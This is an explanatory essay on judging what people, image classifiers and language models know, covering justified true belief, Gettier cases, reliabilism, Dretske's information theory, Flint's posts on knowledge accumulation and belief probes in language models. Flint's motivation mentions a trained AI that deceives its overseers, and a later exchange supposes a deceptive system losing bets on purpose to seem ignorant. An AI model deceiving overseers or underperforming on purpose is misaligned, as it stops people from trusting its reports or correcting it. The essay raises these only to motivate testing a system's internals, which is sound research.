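# Judging what a system knows by how it came to know it: people, image classifiers and language models

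## Background: knowledge, justification and the turn to processes

Process accounts of knowledge are theories in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and rational belief. They judge a belief by what produced it, what sustains it, and whether beliefs produced that way tend to be true. Philosophers developed them mainly for people, though some also wanted to cover animals. The question of what counts as knowledge now also arises for trained computer systems, such as image classifiers, which label pictures, and language models, which answer questions in prose. Like a person, a system can be right by luck, so a correct label or answer is not enough to show that it knows anything.

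### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is so, for instance that Rome is the capital of Italy. Knowing a person and knowing how to ride a bicycle are different matters. The usual starting point is a three-part definition, on which a person S knows a proposition p if and only if

- p is true,
- S believes p, and
- S is justified in believing p.

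Belief here means outright belief, something close to being sure. Justification is whatever makes a belief well founded and not a guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* uses a simple example to explain why knowledge requires justification as well as true belief. A man flips a coin and feels sure, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. When it does, his belief turns out to be true, but he did not know the coin would land that way.

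Verhaegh (2025) argues in *Justified True Belief* that the search for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge grew out of British debates in the 1940s and 1950s, although philosophers often credit this definition to Plato. English-language textbooks from the first decades of the twentieth century rarely tried to define knowledge. Many philosophers of the time held that knowledge is not a kind of belief, and they read Plato as agreeing with them. The reading of Plato as a source of the definition emerged with the later search for one. People long attributed knowledge to one another without such a definition, so it is reasonable to ask how much a judgement about knowledge needs one.

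Soon after the definition became popular, Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described two cases that satisfy all three of its clauses but are not knowledge. An older example shows the same problem. A woman glances at a clock that has kept good time for years. It reads 9:12, so she believes that it is 9:12. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. She had every ordinary reason for her belief, yet hardly anyone would say that she knows the time. Cambridge University Press' *Knowing What Knowing Is* (2018) traces the example to a book that Bertrand Russell published in 1948. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell used it only to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge. Later readers noticed that it is also a counterexample to defining knowledge as justified true belief.

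### From a missing condition to the history of a belief

One early repair was to require that knowledge not be inferred from a falsehood. This handles Gettier's own cases, such as the one in which Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Smith's conclusion is true because Brown happens to be in Barcelona, but it rests on a false premise, since Jones owns no Ford. The repair fails when a belief isn't inferred from anything. In the Stanford entry's example, James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes, without inference, that a dog is there. He is looking at a robot, but his belief is true because a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away.

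In all these cases, the problem seems to be the link between the belief and the fact. Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that for a belief to count as knowledge, the fact that makes it true must help cause it. This made the history of a belief part of the definition of knowledge. Smith and James don't know, on this account, because Brown's being in Barcelona did not help cause Smith's belief, nor did the hidden dog help cause James's.

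Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had proposed a reliability condition on knowledge 34 years before Gettier. In *Knowledge*, a note written in 1929 and published in 1931, he counted a belief as knowledge if it was "(i) true, (ii) certain, (iii) obtained by a reliable process". Tang (2025) points out in *Ramsey's Reliabilism* that by "certain" Ramsey meant practically certain, which leaves room for processes that sometimes fail. Olsson (2016) reports in *Reliabilism* that Ramsey was not satisfied with the third condition, because calling a process unreliable seems to fault only the method, and a good method can start from a false premise. Ramsey therefore required any intermediate beliefs to be true as well, and preferred to speak of a belief "formed in a reliable way". This requirement is close to the ban on false premises. It arguably implies that the woman at the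 clock lacks knowledge, if she relies on a belief that the clock is running.

Unger (1968), in *An Analysis of Factual Knowledge*, dropped justification from the analysis of knowledge and proposed that a man knows that p if and only if it is "not at all accidental" that he is right about p. Suppose a servant makes up a story for fun about a rosebush on the estate, and the landowner believes it. There happens to be a rosebush in a far corner, so the landowner is right, but only by accident, and comes to know only on riding past and seeing the bush. Unger also describes the reverse case, in which someone sees a rosebush, forgets having seen it, and goes on believing in it only because a friend has told a convincing lie. The belief is still true, but the person no longer knows. Knowledge can therefore depend as much on what sustains a belief as on what first caused it.

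Unger admits to having no analysis of "accidental", and two of the paper's examples show how much depends on the word. In the first, a man knows that a shuffled pack holds ninety-nine white cards and one black, and correctly concludes that the top card is white. Unger finds no clear answer to whether he knew it. In the second, a man does a hundred additions on paper, checks them, and gets ninety-nine right. Unger says he plainly knew each of those ninety-nine sums. The success rate is the same in both examples but the verdicts differ, so people must go by more than the success rate when they judge whether someone knows something.

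In 1973, David Armstrong proposed the thermometer as a model of knowledge, to replace the talk of accident. A good thermometer's reading indicates the temperature because, given how the instrument works, it would not show 20 degrees unless the room were at about 20 degrees. A belief that amounts to knowledge indicates a fact in the same way. Armstrong meant this for beliefs that people hold without inferring them from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) calls it an "indicator" theory, because it concerns the tie between belief and fact more than the psychological steps in between. The model fits the stopped clock well, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees gives a correct reading but does not indicate the temperature. Even a working thermometer does not know the temperature, so the model explains only what must be true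 of a belief for it to be knowledge, not what it takes to have a belief.

In 1979, Goldman extended the idea to justification with process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. The theory does not by itself resolve the clock case that began the search. Reading a clock that has kept good time for years is, by most ways of counting, a reliable way to tell the time, yet the woman still does not know the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge, a definition that replaces the justification condition with a reliability condition fails on many of the same counterexamples. Philosophers have therefore added further conditions to rule out luck, including sensitivity (she would not have held the belief had it been false) and safety (the belief could not easily have been false).

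### Tokens, types and what the believer can see

A process token is one particular event of forming a belief, such as this woman's glance at this clock on a Tuesday. A process type is a repeatable kind to which the event belongs, such as telling the time from a household clock. The reliability of a type is the share of true beliefs among those it produces, or would produce, over a stated range of cases:

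reliability = true beliefs produced ÷ all beliefs produced

The words "or would produce" concern which cases count toward reliability. If only actual cases count, reliability is a frequency, and a method used once, with success, has a perfect record. Reliability is a propensity if it also depends on what the method would do on other occasions. Goldman never fixed how high the share of true beliefs must be, except that it can be less than 1 and must be well above one half. For inference, the measure is conditional reliability, which a process has if it mostly gives true outputs when its inputs are true.

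Only a type of process has a success rate, and each token belongs to many types. The woman's glance is a case of reading a household clock, which nearly always gives the right time. It is also a case of reading a stopped clock, which, with a twelve-hour dial, is right for 2 of the day's 1,440 minutes, or about 0.14 per cent. The generality problem is the question of which type's success rate to use when judging a token.

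Suppose a second woman looks at an identical clock that is running, and her experience is the same as the first woman's. Internalists hold that justification depends on what is accessible to the believer, so both women are justified or neither is. Externalists allow justification to depend on facts the believer cannot see, such as how often the method succeeds, so they may, but need not, treat the two women differently.

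Unger gives an extreme externalist case in which a man inherits a crystal ball that always reports the truth. The man has good grounds to think it almost never does, but he cannot help believing it. Unger concludes that he knows what the ball reports, even though he has no justification for believing it. Many readers will object that knowledge requires justification. The American philosopher Fred Dretske challenged them with a simpler case: if an animal inherits a perfectly reliable way of forming beliefs, what would it gain from a justification for thinking its beliefs reliable? Olsson says one attraction of reliabilism is that it might ascribe knowledge to higher animals, small children and "certain artificial devices".

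According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, philosophers since Descartes have mostly held the opposing view, that a justified believer should be able to give reasons. Goldman at first avoided the word "justification" for this reason, and some reliabilists still say that knowledge does not require justification. The dispute is partly about the word, but it is also about whether being reliably right is enough for knowledge when a system can offer nothing to support its answers.

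### Three senses of "a process account"

The four theories so far each try to define knowledge or justification by stating a condition for it, so a single convincing counterexample counts against any of them. Ramsey's condition for knowledge and Goldman's 1979 condition for justification both concern the process that produces a belief. Armstrong's condition concerns indication and Unger's concerns accident, so their theories are better described as related to process theories than as examples of them.

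Alex Flint, who writes on AI alignment, asks what has to happen in a material system for knowledge to accumulate in it. An answer would describe arrangements of matter and their relation to their surroundings. It could apply to a notebook or a computer without anyone first deciding whether it has beliefs.

One can also rank processes by how well they lead to the truth without defining "knowledge" or "justified". The epistemologist William Alston came to this view in 2005. He thought that philosophers meant different things by "justification" and would do better to study the various features that make beliefs good to have. Tang finds a hint of the same view in Ramsey, who asked how to assess a person's habit of inferring from a toadstool's being yellow that it is unwholesome. Ramsey answered that the best degree of confidence for such a person equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that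 are unwholesome. In another paper he called it "really a mistake" to bring in the idea of the reasonable when "usually" would do. Tang doubts that this was Ramsey's settled opinion, since Ramsey wrote freely of justified judgements in a manuscript from the same period. Ramsey can therefore be cited both for defining knowledge by processes and for evaluating processes without a definition. Engineers who test machine-learning systems mostly take the second approach, reporting how often a system is right and on what data.

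### How classifiers and language models are trained and tested

An image classifier is a network of simple calculations that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a list, such as "cat" or "barn". The label with the top score is its answer. The calculations use adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them, which typically start out random. To train the network, engineers gather pictures that people have labeled correctly. A training program runs a batch of these pictures through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and calculates a number called the loss, which grows as the scores for the right labels shrink. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats these steps many thousands of times.

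By the end of training, the network usually labels its training pictures well, but a large network can do this by in effect storing those pictures with their labels, and still do badly on any others. So the engineers keep some labelled pictures out of training, and these are called held-out test data. If the finished network labels 950 of 1,000 held-out pictures correctly, its accuracy is 95 per cent, and that figure estimates its reliability in the sense defined above. Careful teams use a further set, the validation data, to choose between versions of the network, because choosing by test score would tune the network to the test data.

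*Epistemic justification in (Hu)man and Machine*, an essay that tests process reliabilism on a chatbot, says that guarantees about performance require training data that are representative of what the system encounters in use. If the two differ, which is called a distribution shift, the 95 per cent estimate may be badly wrong.

A language model is first trained on text that nobody has labelled. A program splits the text into words or parts of words, and the network gives a probability to every possible next piece. The correct answer is the piece that actually comes next in the text. If the network gave that piece probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and very large when *p* is close to 0. Training on enormous quantities of text lowers the average loss. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions unevenly, so developers usually train it further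 on sample answers, people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and arithmetic or programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Of these targets, only the checkable problems reward correctness more or less directly. A predicted piece of text counts as right if it matches what the writer wrote, even if the writer was wrong, and people can prefer a fluent answer to a correct one. The essay on the chatbot also notes a problem in the data, which is that language models have reproduced the pattern in their training text of tying certain professions to men or to women. Even so, the essay initially concludes that a chatbot is not guessing if it repeatedly names capital cities correctly because its method draws on patterns in its data, and that a reliabilist could call its answers justified.

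Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed ways of marking the answers. Holding out test data is harder for language models than for image classifiers, because the training text may include much of the public web, and so may include the test questions with their answers. If it does, a high score partly measures recall of the test. Testers respond by searching for overlaps with the training text, writing new questions or keeping their questions private. Many systems also now search the web or run programs before they answer, so the process that produces the answer includes more than the network.

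### The steps of the judgement

Someone who wants to judge whether a person, a classifier or a language model knows a particular thing can proceed in this order:

1. Find the state in the system that could be knowledge.
2. Trace how that state came about and what keeps it in place.
3. Describe the process, which means settling on a type.
4. Choose the conditions in which to judge it.
5. Measure how often it gives true results in those conditions.
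6. Rule out that this particular success was luck.
7. Look for defeaters, that is, information that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have, and check whether the system can detect them.

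## Telling knowledge apart from stored information

The first step in judging what a system knows is to find a state in it that could be knowledge. This is hard because almost anything carries traces of its surroundings. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of six posts, Flint (2021) imagines someone pointing to one region of a closed physical system and claiming that knowledge is accumulating there. How could anyone test the claim?

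The system might be a shipping container with animals, plants and computers inside. The tester cannot assume which parts are agents or how they encode what they know. Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, explains that this restriction comes from a worry about trained AI systems. A robot vacuum cleaner might build a detailed model of how the people in the house behave, and its owner might want to switch it off for that reason. Questioning the robot would not help if training had made it deceive its overseers, so the test has to examine its internal workings. Flint therefore wanted necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge at the level of physics, without "agent" or "computer" as basic notions, and left a practical method of detection for later.

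### Resemblance and mutual information

A paper chart looks like the coast it maps. The same chart can be stored as a computer file, and nothing in a snapshot of the memory cells looks like a coast. Knowledge can therefore accumulate in a region without the region coming to resemble its surroundings. The file is linked to the coast because a different coast would have led to a different file, and a tester can discover this only by comparing many possible situations.

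Mutual information measures a tie of this kind. It is the amount by which learning the state X of one thing reduces uncertainty about the state Y of another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, its uncertainty in bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out Y. If the possible states have probabilities *p*, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. In the container, a tester could place an object in a different spot on each of many runs, let a computer with a camera find it, and check whether the computer's physical state varies with the object's position. The tester would not need to know how the computer represents positions.

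Suppose that a road turns left or right with equal probability, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. A recorder that always stores the direction correctly leaves no uncertainty, and its mutual information with the road is 1 bit. A driving system has an internal guess that is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever way the road turns. For someone who reads the guess, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

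so the guess carries about 0.53 bits. The driving system gets the lower figure, although it is the only one of the two that steers by what it holds. A driving system whose guess was wrong every time would get the full 1 bit, because an observer could work out the turn by reversing the guess. Mutual information measures what an informed observer could learn from a state, which is a different matter from whether the system itself has things right.

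Flint's counterexample to equating knowledge with mutual information is a rock in orbit round the Earth. Light from the Earth strikes the rock and disturbs its particles, so its surface gradually acquires traces of human affairs. Other impacts blur these traces, so how much they reveal is open to dispute, but hardly anyone would say the rock knows even a little about human affairs. Self-knowledge poses a separate problem. Any object already has the maximum possible mutual information with itself, so a computer that maps its own processor through an electron microscope gains no knowledge by this measure.

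### Recordings and models

The traces on the rock are hard to retrieve, whereas a computer's memory is built for retrieval. Flint tries to capture this difference with the idea of a digital abstraction layer, which groups a system's detailed physical states so that the present group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in vastly many ways, but engineers sort these arrangements into "high" and "low", and those labels alone are enough to predict what the computer will do next. The four bases of DNA are another such grouping. Flint proposes counting only the mutual information between these high-level states and the world, which includes genes and computer files but excludes the marks that stray light leaves on a rock.

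If knowledge is measured by mutual information, a video camera that records everything also has knowledge, and more of it than a person who forgets the details but can build a model of what happened and act on it. By the data processing inequality, no computation on data can increase its mutual information with something else. So if the driving system computes its guess from the recorder's file, the guess cannot have more mutual information with the road than the file does. By this measure, turning raw observations into a working model is never a gain, and it is a loss whenever the model leaves something out. Yet the vacuum cleaner's owner would worry much more about it having a model of human psychology than about it storing some video.

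Other researchers have defined information so that computation can add to it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break the code. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use, and define usable information as

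I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where each term is the lowest average loss that any method in V can achieve, without X and then with it. The loss is −log *p*, as in the training of language models. If V includes every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V includes only methods for reading plain text, decryption raises the usable information from about zero.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of a game and practice against itself. The rules and training method have short descriptions, so by standard measures the trained network contains almost no information. The paper proposes an alternative measure, epiplexity, which takes the model that gives the shortest total description of some data within a fixed limit on computation, and counts only the part of the description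 that specifies the model. A photograph with its pixels shuffled has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has no pattern to learn.

Both ideas help with the video camera, but neither is the definition Flint wanted. Usable information depends on whose abilities determine V. For the vacuum cleaner, V could be the predictions its control program can make from its memory. Hours of video would then count for little and a compact model of the household would count for a lot, but someone would first have to identify the control program. Epiplexity measures pattern in data, whether or not the data are accurate, so a network trained on a large, consistent body of fiction could score well.

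### The kidnapping test

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) considers the proposal that knowledge is accumulating when an entity's actions become more finely tuned to one particular configuration of its surroundings. This proposal focuses on what a system does rather than what it stores.

The first example is a computer that has to send a message to a satellite and has power for only one transmission. At the start it has no information about the satellite's position, and its chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. It scans the sky and combines noisy radio signals into an estimate of the position. As the estimate becomes more precise, the computer becomes more likely to succeed if the satellite is close to the estimated position and less likely if it is elsewhere. Just before the transmission, success depends almost entirely on the satellite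 being where the computer estimates it is.

This growing dependence is surprising because people usually think knowledge makes them more flexible. It arises because acting on information means committing to it. Flint also imagines someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. The newcomer now gets by much better in the actual world, but worse in any world where search engines give false answers. The dependence does no harm as long as the search engine is accurate.

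This suggests a way to detect knowledge from outside, which Flint describes as kidnapping the agent:

1. Let the system run in one environment, such as a track with a right turn ahead.
2. At a chosen moment, move it to a similar environment, such as a track with a left turn, without altering its internal state.
3. Measure how well it performs there.
4. Compare this with how well it would have performed there if it had been in that environment from the start.
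5. Repeat with many similar environments. The more systematic the shortfall, the more knowledge the system had accumulated about its original surroundings.

A go-kart that uses a camera to estimate the next turn does badly after the switch, because it has already begun to steer for the wrong one. A simpler kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, then corrects its course and continues. It takes the left turn just as it would have without the switch, so by this test it has no knowledge of the track. With sensors and a hard drive bolted on, the simpler kart may then have more mutual information with the track than the camera kart does, but it still drives the same way, so the test result doesn't change.

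In the road example, a driving system guesses correctly 90 per cent of the time when the turn ahead is a left turn from the start. When a left turn replaces a right turn at the last moment, too late for the system to look again, it guesses correctly only 10 per cent of the time, a shortfall of 80 percentage points. The shortfall is zero for a recorder that has no effect on the steering.

However, a shortfall can have causes other than knowledge. A kart that has picked up mud on a wet track will perform worse on a dry track than a kart that started there, but mud on the tyres is not knowledge of the weather. Some knowledge also causes no shortfall. If a kart has learned how its tyres grip, and they grip the same way on every track in the comparison, moving the kart does not make it perform worse. The test can reveal only knowledge of things that differ between the chosen environments.

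Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, had already proposed a related test that measures performance by survival. They imagine swapping rocks between fields. Over the next year the rocks last as long as they would have otherwise, so their correlations with their old fields were not helping them last. Hurricanes moved over other warm seas also keep going for the next hour. But birds that have hidden food in a forest cannot find it after being moved to a random new place, and more of them die within the year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define a system's semantic information as the least amount of correlation that preserves its full chance of survival. On their account, correlation is necessary for semantic information but not sufficient. They deliberately leave out a system's origin and history so that the theory can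 apply to synthetic organisms and other things that natural selection did not produce. A process account of knowledge would also need the history, since the birds' memories might match the forest by luck.

### The ship that sinks with its map

Suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. The definition by action implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, because no action ever depended on the map. But a visitor could have watched the map improve, and Flint finds it strange to deny that the map was knowledge.

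A commenter called Pattern did not see much of a problem, because the ship was acquiring information and the knowledge was lost when it sank. Flint replied that this is the natural thing to say, but that under the definition the ship never had any knowledge to lose. The point also matters for the vacuum cleaner, because its owner would want to know about the machine's model of human psychology before the machine acted on it.

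John Wentworth, replying to Flint, described a model from economics in which knowledge can be identified before anyone acts on it. An agent chooses in advance what to do in every possible state of the world. Missing information constrains this choice, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart must do the same thing in both. Wentworth's example is a medieval smith whose iron may have either of two compositions. With two treatments available, there are four possible plans, but a smith who cannot distinguish the compositions can carry out only the two that treat all iron alike. A slip of paper with a different symbol for each composition makes the other two plans possible, even before the smith treats any iron. An unused map could count as knowledge in the same way, because it adds to the plans open to a navigator. However, the model presupposes an agent with a list of options, which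 a tester looking only at the physics does not have.

Charlie Steiner argued that the map seems to be knowledge because people expect maps to have readers. They classify it by what maps are normally for, even if nobody reads this one. If so, whether an object contains knowledge depends partly on who can use it, and judging by the object's physical description alone will keep giving odd answers in some cases.

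The commenter duck_master defended mutual information as basically the right definition. On this view, the rock does hold knowledge of human affairs when treated as a quantum object, because someone who examined it for long enough could recover that knowledge, but it holds much less when treated as an ordinary lump of stone. Another commenter asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, and duck_master answered that an object lacks knowledge of a particular fact when it bears no relation to that fact. For abstract facts such as 1 + 1 = 2, duck_master looked instead to what an agent would answer or bet. Flint agreed that information can be extracted from the rock, but wanted a word for information that is ready for use. Flint also thought that bets would be a good measure if one could trust them, but that a deceptive system might lose money on purpose to seem ignorant. duck_master then suggested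 that information is ready for use when its representation is simple enough. Flint replied that notches in a piece of wood can record the moon's path very simply and still be less useful than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics stored as a computer file.

Chloe Thompson proposed measuring the knowledge that an object *r* holds about a fact *x* by K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest one that does so given *r*. Thompson soon noticed that this does not capture ease of use, because a short program can take a very long time to run. The measure deliberately ignores how the object came about. If someone puts a dot on a map at random and it happens to mark the right place, the map contains knowledge of that place by this measure. Thompson counted this as an advantage, because one could then assess an inscription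 on a rock from space without knowing who or what made it. A process theorist would treat the dot like the stopped clock, as right only by luck.

Flint began the series without a good definition of knowledge and was still looking for one after four attempts. The four counterexamples show that correlation with the world is too common to be knowledge and that requiring actual use is too strict, but they do not show that a definition is impossible. The judgements about the camera and the ship are also in tension. The camera's recording does not count as equal to a model because nobody has turned it into something that can guide action, yet the ship's map counts even though it guides no action. Both judgements make sense if knowledge is information in a form that can guide action, which is close to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's idea of it. That definition would still need to specify whose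 action, and in what circumstances.

### Dretske's alternative: a belief that information causes

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, also begins with information and no minds, but brings in belief before calling anything knowledge. The theory defines information for single signals. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

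where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The link must also be lawful. One telephone may ring whenever someone dials another number, but if this is pure coincidence, the ringing carries no information about the dialling. As Jaeger (2004) states the resulting theory of knowledge, a subject knows that *s* is F if and only if the subject believes it and the information that *s* is F causes or sustains the belief.

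A magnetic disk can carry information in this sense even if no one can extract it. Dretske can therefore agree with duck_master that a rock or a recorder may carry information about people, and still deny that it knows anything, because it has no beliefs. The ship's sailors do know where the coast lies, as long as their beliefs about it come from the information in their survey, even if they drown the next day. Dretske also explains what makes something a belief. It is an internal structure that acquired the job of carrying a certain kind of information while the system was learning. Whether a state is a belief therefore depends on its history, which a physical snapshot would not reveal.

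Requiring a probability of 1 is much stricter than anything Flint proposes. The driving system's guess has 0.53 bits of mutual information with the road, but on this definition it never carries the information that the road turns right. Dretske gives three reasons for being so strict. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that *s* is F and the information that *s* is G without carrying the information that *s* is both. Second, information could be lost along a chain of good copies, because two links at 0.91 each may give only about 0.83 from end to end, which is below 0.9. Third, someone who draws a ball, without looking, from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that the person has the information that it is.

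Suppes, in *Probability and information*, his commentary on Dretske, objects that almost nothing in real life meets Dretske's standard. Geiger counters miss some particles and click when there are none, and physicists have long reported their measurements with standard errors, but it would be absurd to conclude that their experiments convey no information. Suppes also accepts some loss along a chain of copies, since people expect messages to degrade as they pass from one person to the next. Image classifiers fall short of the standard too. If 95 per cent of the pictures that a network labels "barn" show barns, the label alone does not carry the information, in Dretske's sense, that a given picture shows one. Dretske counts only the alternatives that are relevant in the circumstances, which can bring the probability back up to 1, but someone has to decide which alternatives are relevant. Reliabilists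 such as Goldman instead accept a success rate below 1, so they need another explanation of why nobody knows the colour of a ball still hidden in the hand.

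## Deciding what in the system could count as a belief

To measure a system's reliability, a judge must first decide what to count as a belief. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but completes "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate how answers can change with the wording. One judge might find two beliefs, one of them true. Another might find a single unstable belief, and a third might say that the model has no belief about Germany's capital.

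### Dispositions, labels and scores

In a person, the usual candidate for a belief is a disposition to assert and act. Someone who believes that the ice on a lake is thin will tend to say so, stay off it and call the children back. Robert Stalnaker put action first in *Inquiry* (1984). On his account, to believe something is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Knowledge is then information available to guide what a person does. Someone judging what a person believes can therefore check their behaviour instead of taking their word for it. But action depends on desires as well as beliefs. A boy who walks out onto the ice may think it is thick, or he may know that it is thin and want to impress his friends.

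Information can also be available for one purpose and not for another. Most people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet they agree at once that "dreamt" does. Stalnaker held that in cases like this, people have the information but cannot access it for every purpose. If that is right, the question of whether someone knows something is incomplete until we specify what they must be able to do with the information.

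An image classifier has no desires and does only one thing, so its label is the obvious candidate for a belief. Labels are easy to count and to mark as right or wrong. But the network has to return one, so a classifier whose list contains only "cat" and "barn" will give one of those labels to a picture of a bicycle, where a person could decline to answer. Engineers can work around this by ignoring any label whose score falls below a cut-off. Scores also let them measure calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence.

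The score a label needs to count as a belief affects the network's measured reliability. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pictures and gets 950 right. Of those 1,000 labels, 800 have scores above 0.9, and 792 of these are right. The network's reliability is 95 per cent if every label counts as a belief and 99 per cent if only the labels scoring above 0.9 do. Nothing in the network determines which figure is correct.

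### Answers and internal states in a language model

With a language model, the simplest choice is to treat a single answer as the belief, as most benchmarks in effect do. But these systems often pick each piece of text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. *BeliefScope* (2026) tested three models three times on each question. A Gemma model made the same choice all three times in 98.6 per cent of cases and a Qwen model in 97.9 per cent, but a Llama model did so in only 48.6 per cent, so a single answer from the Llama model is weak evidence of any settled state.

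The judge can instead look for a pattern across many questions. Fierro and colleagues define a strict kind of belief, in which the model must have high confidence in a statement compared with competing statements, believe everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies its negation. They tested a small model, Llama-3-8B, on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It therefore lacked the strict kind of belief, and so did not know that platypuses are mammals by that standard. It did know this by a looser standard, which covers only relevant consequences and allows exceptions.

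The example is a harsh test of the model, since many people who know about platypuses would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals in general don't. No one believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so by the strict standard people wouldn't have beliefs either.

How steady a model looks also depends on which changes the judge tries. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) compared two ways of changing a question without changing its information. Rewording left the measured uncertainty equivalent in at least 93.8 per cent of cases, but moving the evidence to the front did so in as few as 70.8 per cent. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) also tests behaviour. It counts a change in what a model states, or in which software tool it chooses to call, as a shift in belief. This is closest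 to how people judge one another, and it has the same weakness, since a change in action may come from a change in aim rather than belief.

Researchers can test for belief without asking the model questions by using a probe, a small classifier whose input is the network's activations, the numbers that the network calculates on the way to its output. They train the probe on activations from statements they have labelled true or false, then apply it to new statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) uses this method to sort statements into three groups, treating a reading of "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement. A probe can detect a state that the model's answers don't reveal, but it can also detect information that has no effect on those answers. Flint's example of a hard drive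 on a go-kart illustrates this problem. Different probes may also give different readings of the same network.

### Researchers' opinions in 2024

A judge who has picked a candidate may still doubt that it is the kind of state that can be knowledge. In 2024, Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 researchers about this. About half called themselves philosophers, and just over a third called themselves computer scientists. They rated five definitions of knowledge from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely) and answered four general questions. In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

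| Definition or question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agree, 33.9% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge is a basic state that has no further analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Knowledge is true belief that comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge is belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |
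| Can non-human entities know things? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The groups were small, and 11 per cent of the philosophers is only about six people. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in their wording of the prediction definition put some respondents off. But few of the philosophers denied that non-humans can know things, so their doubts were not about machines or animals in general. The most popular definition in both groups was also the hardest to test on a language model, because it requires the belief to come from aiming at the truth.

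### Instrumental knowledge

In 2024, the philosopher L. A. Paul and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", a lesser kind of knowledge that they gain by using next-word prediction as an instrument. People also have "worldly" knowledge, which draws on mental models of how things in the world are arranged and affect one another. By training on text, a language model learns the structure of tasks such as answering a question or continuing a story. Yildirim and Paul left open how far this structure reflects the world.

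In January 2026 Paul extended the approach to belief, with a taxonomy that runs from worms and ants to machines. Ants show why someone might want a grade of belief below the human one. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food walks straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves the ant before it sets off, it walks to where the nest would have been if it hadn't been moved. Some state of the ant represents the direction of the nest and steers the ant, and that state can be right or wrong. Few people would add that the ant has reasons or could reconsider. An instrumental belief is likewise a state that can be identified by what it does. To judge what a model believes about the capital of Germany in this sense, one would look for a state that guides the model's answers wherever that fact matters, and set aside whether the model understands what a capital is.

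Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, object to Yildirim and Paul's proposal partly because, they argue, it treats language models as agents when they are only models. A weather model tracks the weather well, and people use it to gain knowledge, but nobody thinks it wants or believes anything. The comparison fits a network that only assigns probabilities to text. It less clearly fits a system that searches the web, runs programs and corrects its own errors to reach a goal that a user has set.

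### The parrot and the pattern completer

The philosopher Robert Brandom compares a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red with a person who does the same. Both respond reliably to red things, but Brandom argues that only the person applies the concept *red*, and that a thermometer likewise doesn't grasp the concept of 70 degrees. He thinks grasping a concept means being able to draw the inferences that go with it, such as that a red thing is coloured and is not green all over.

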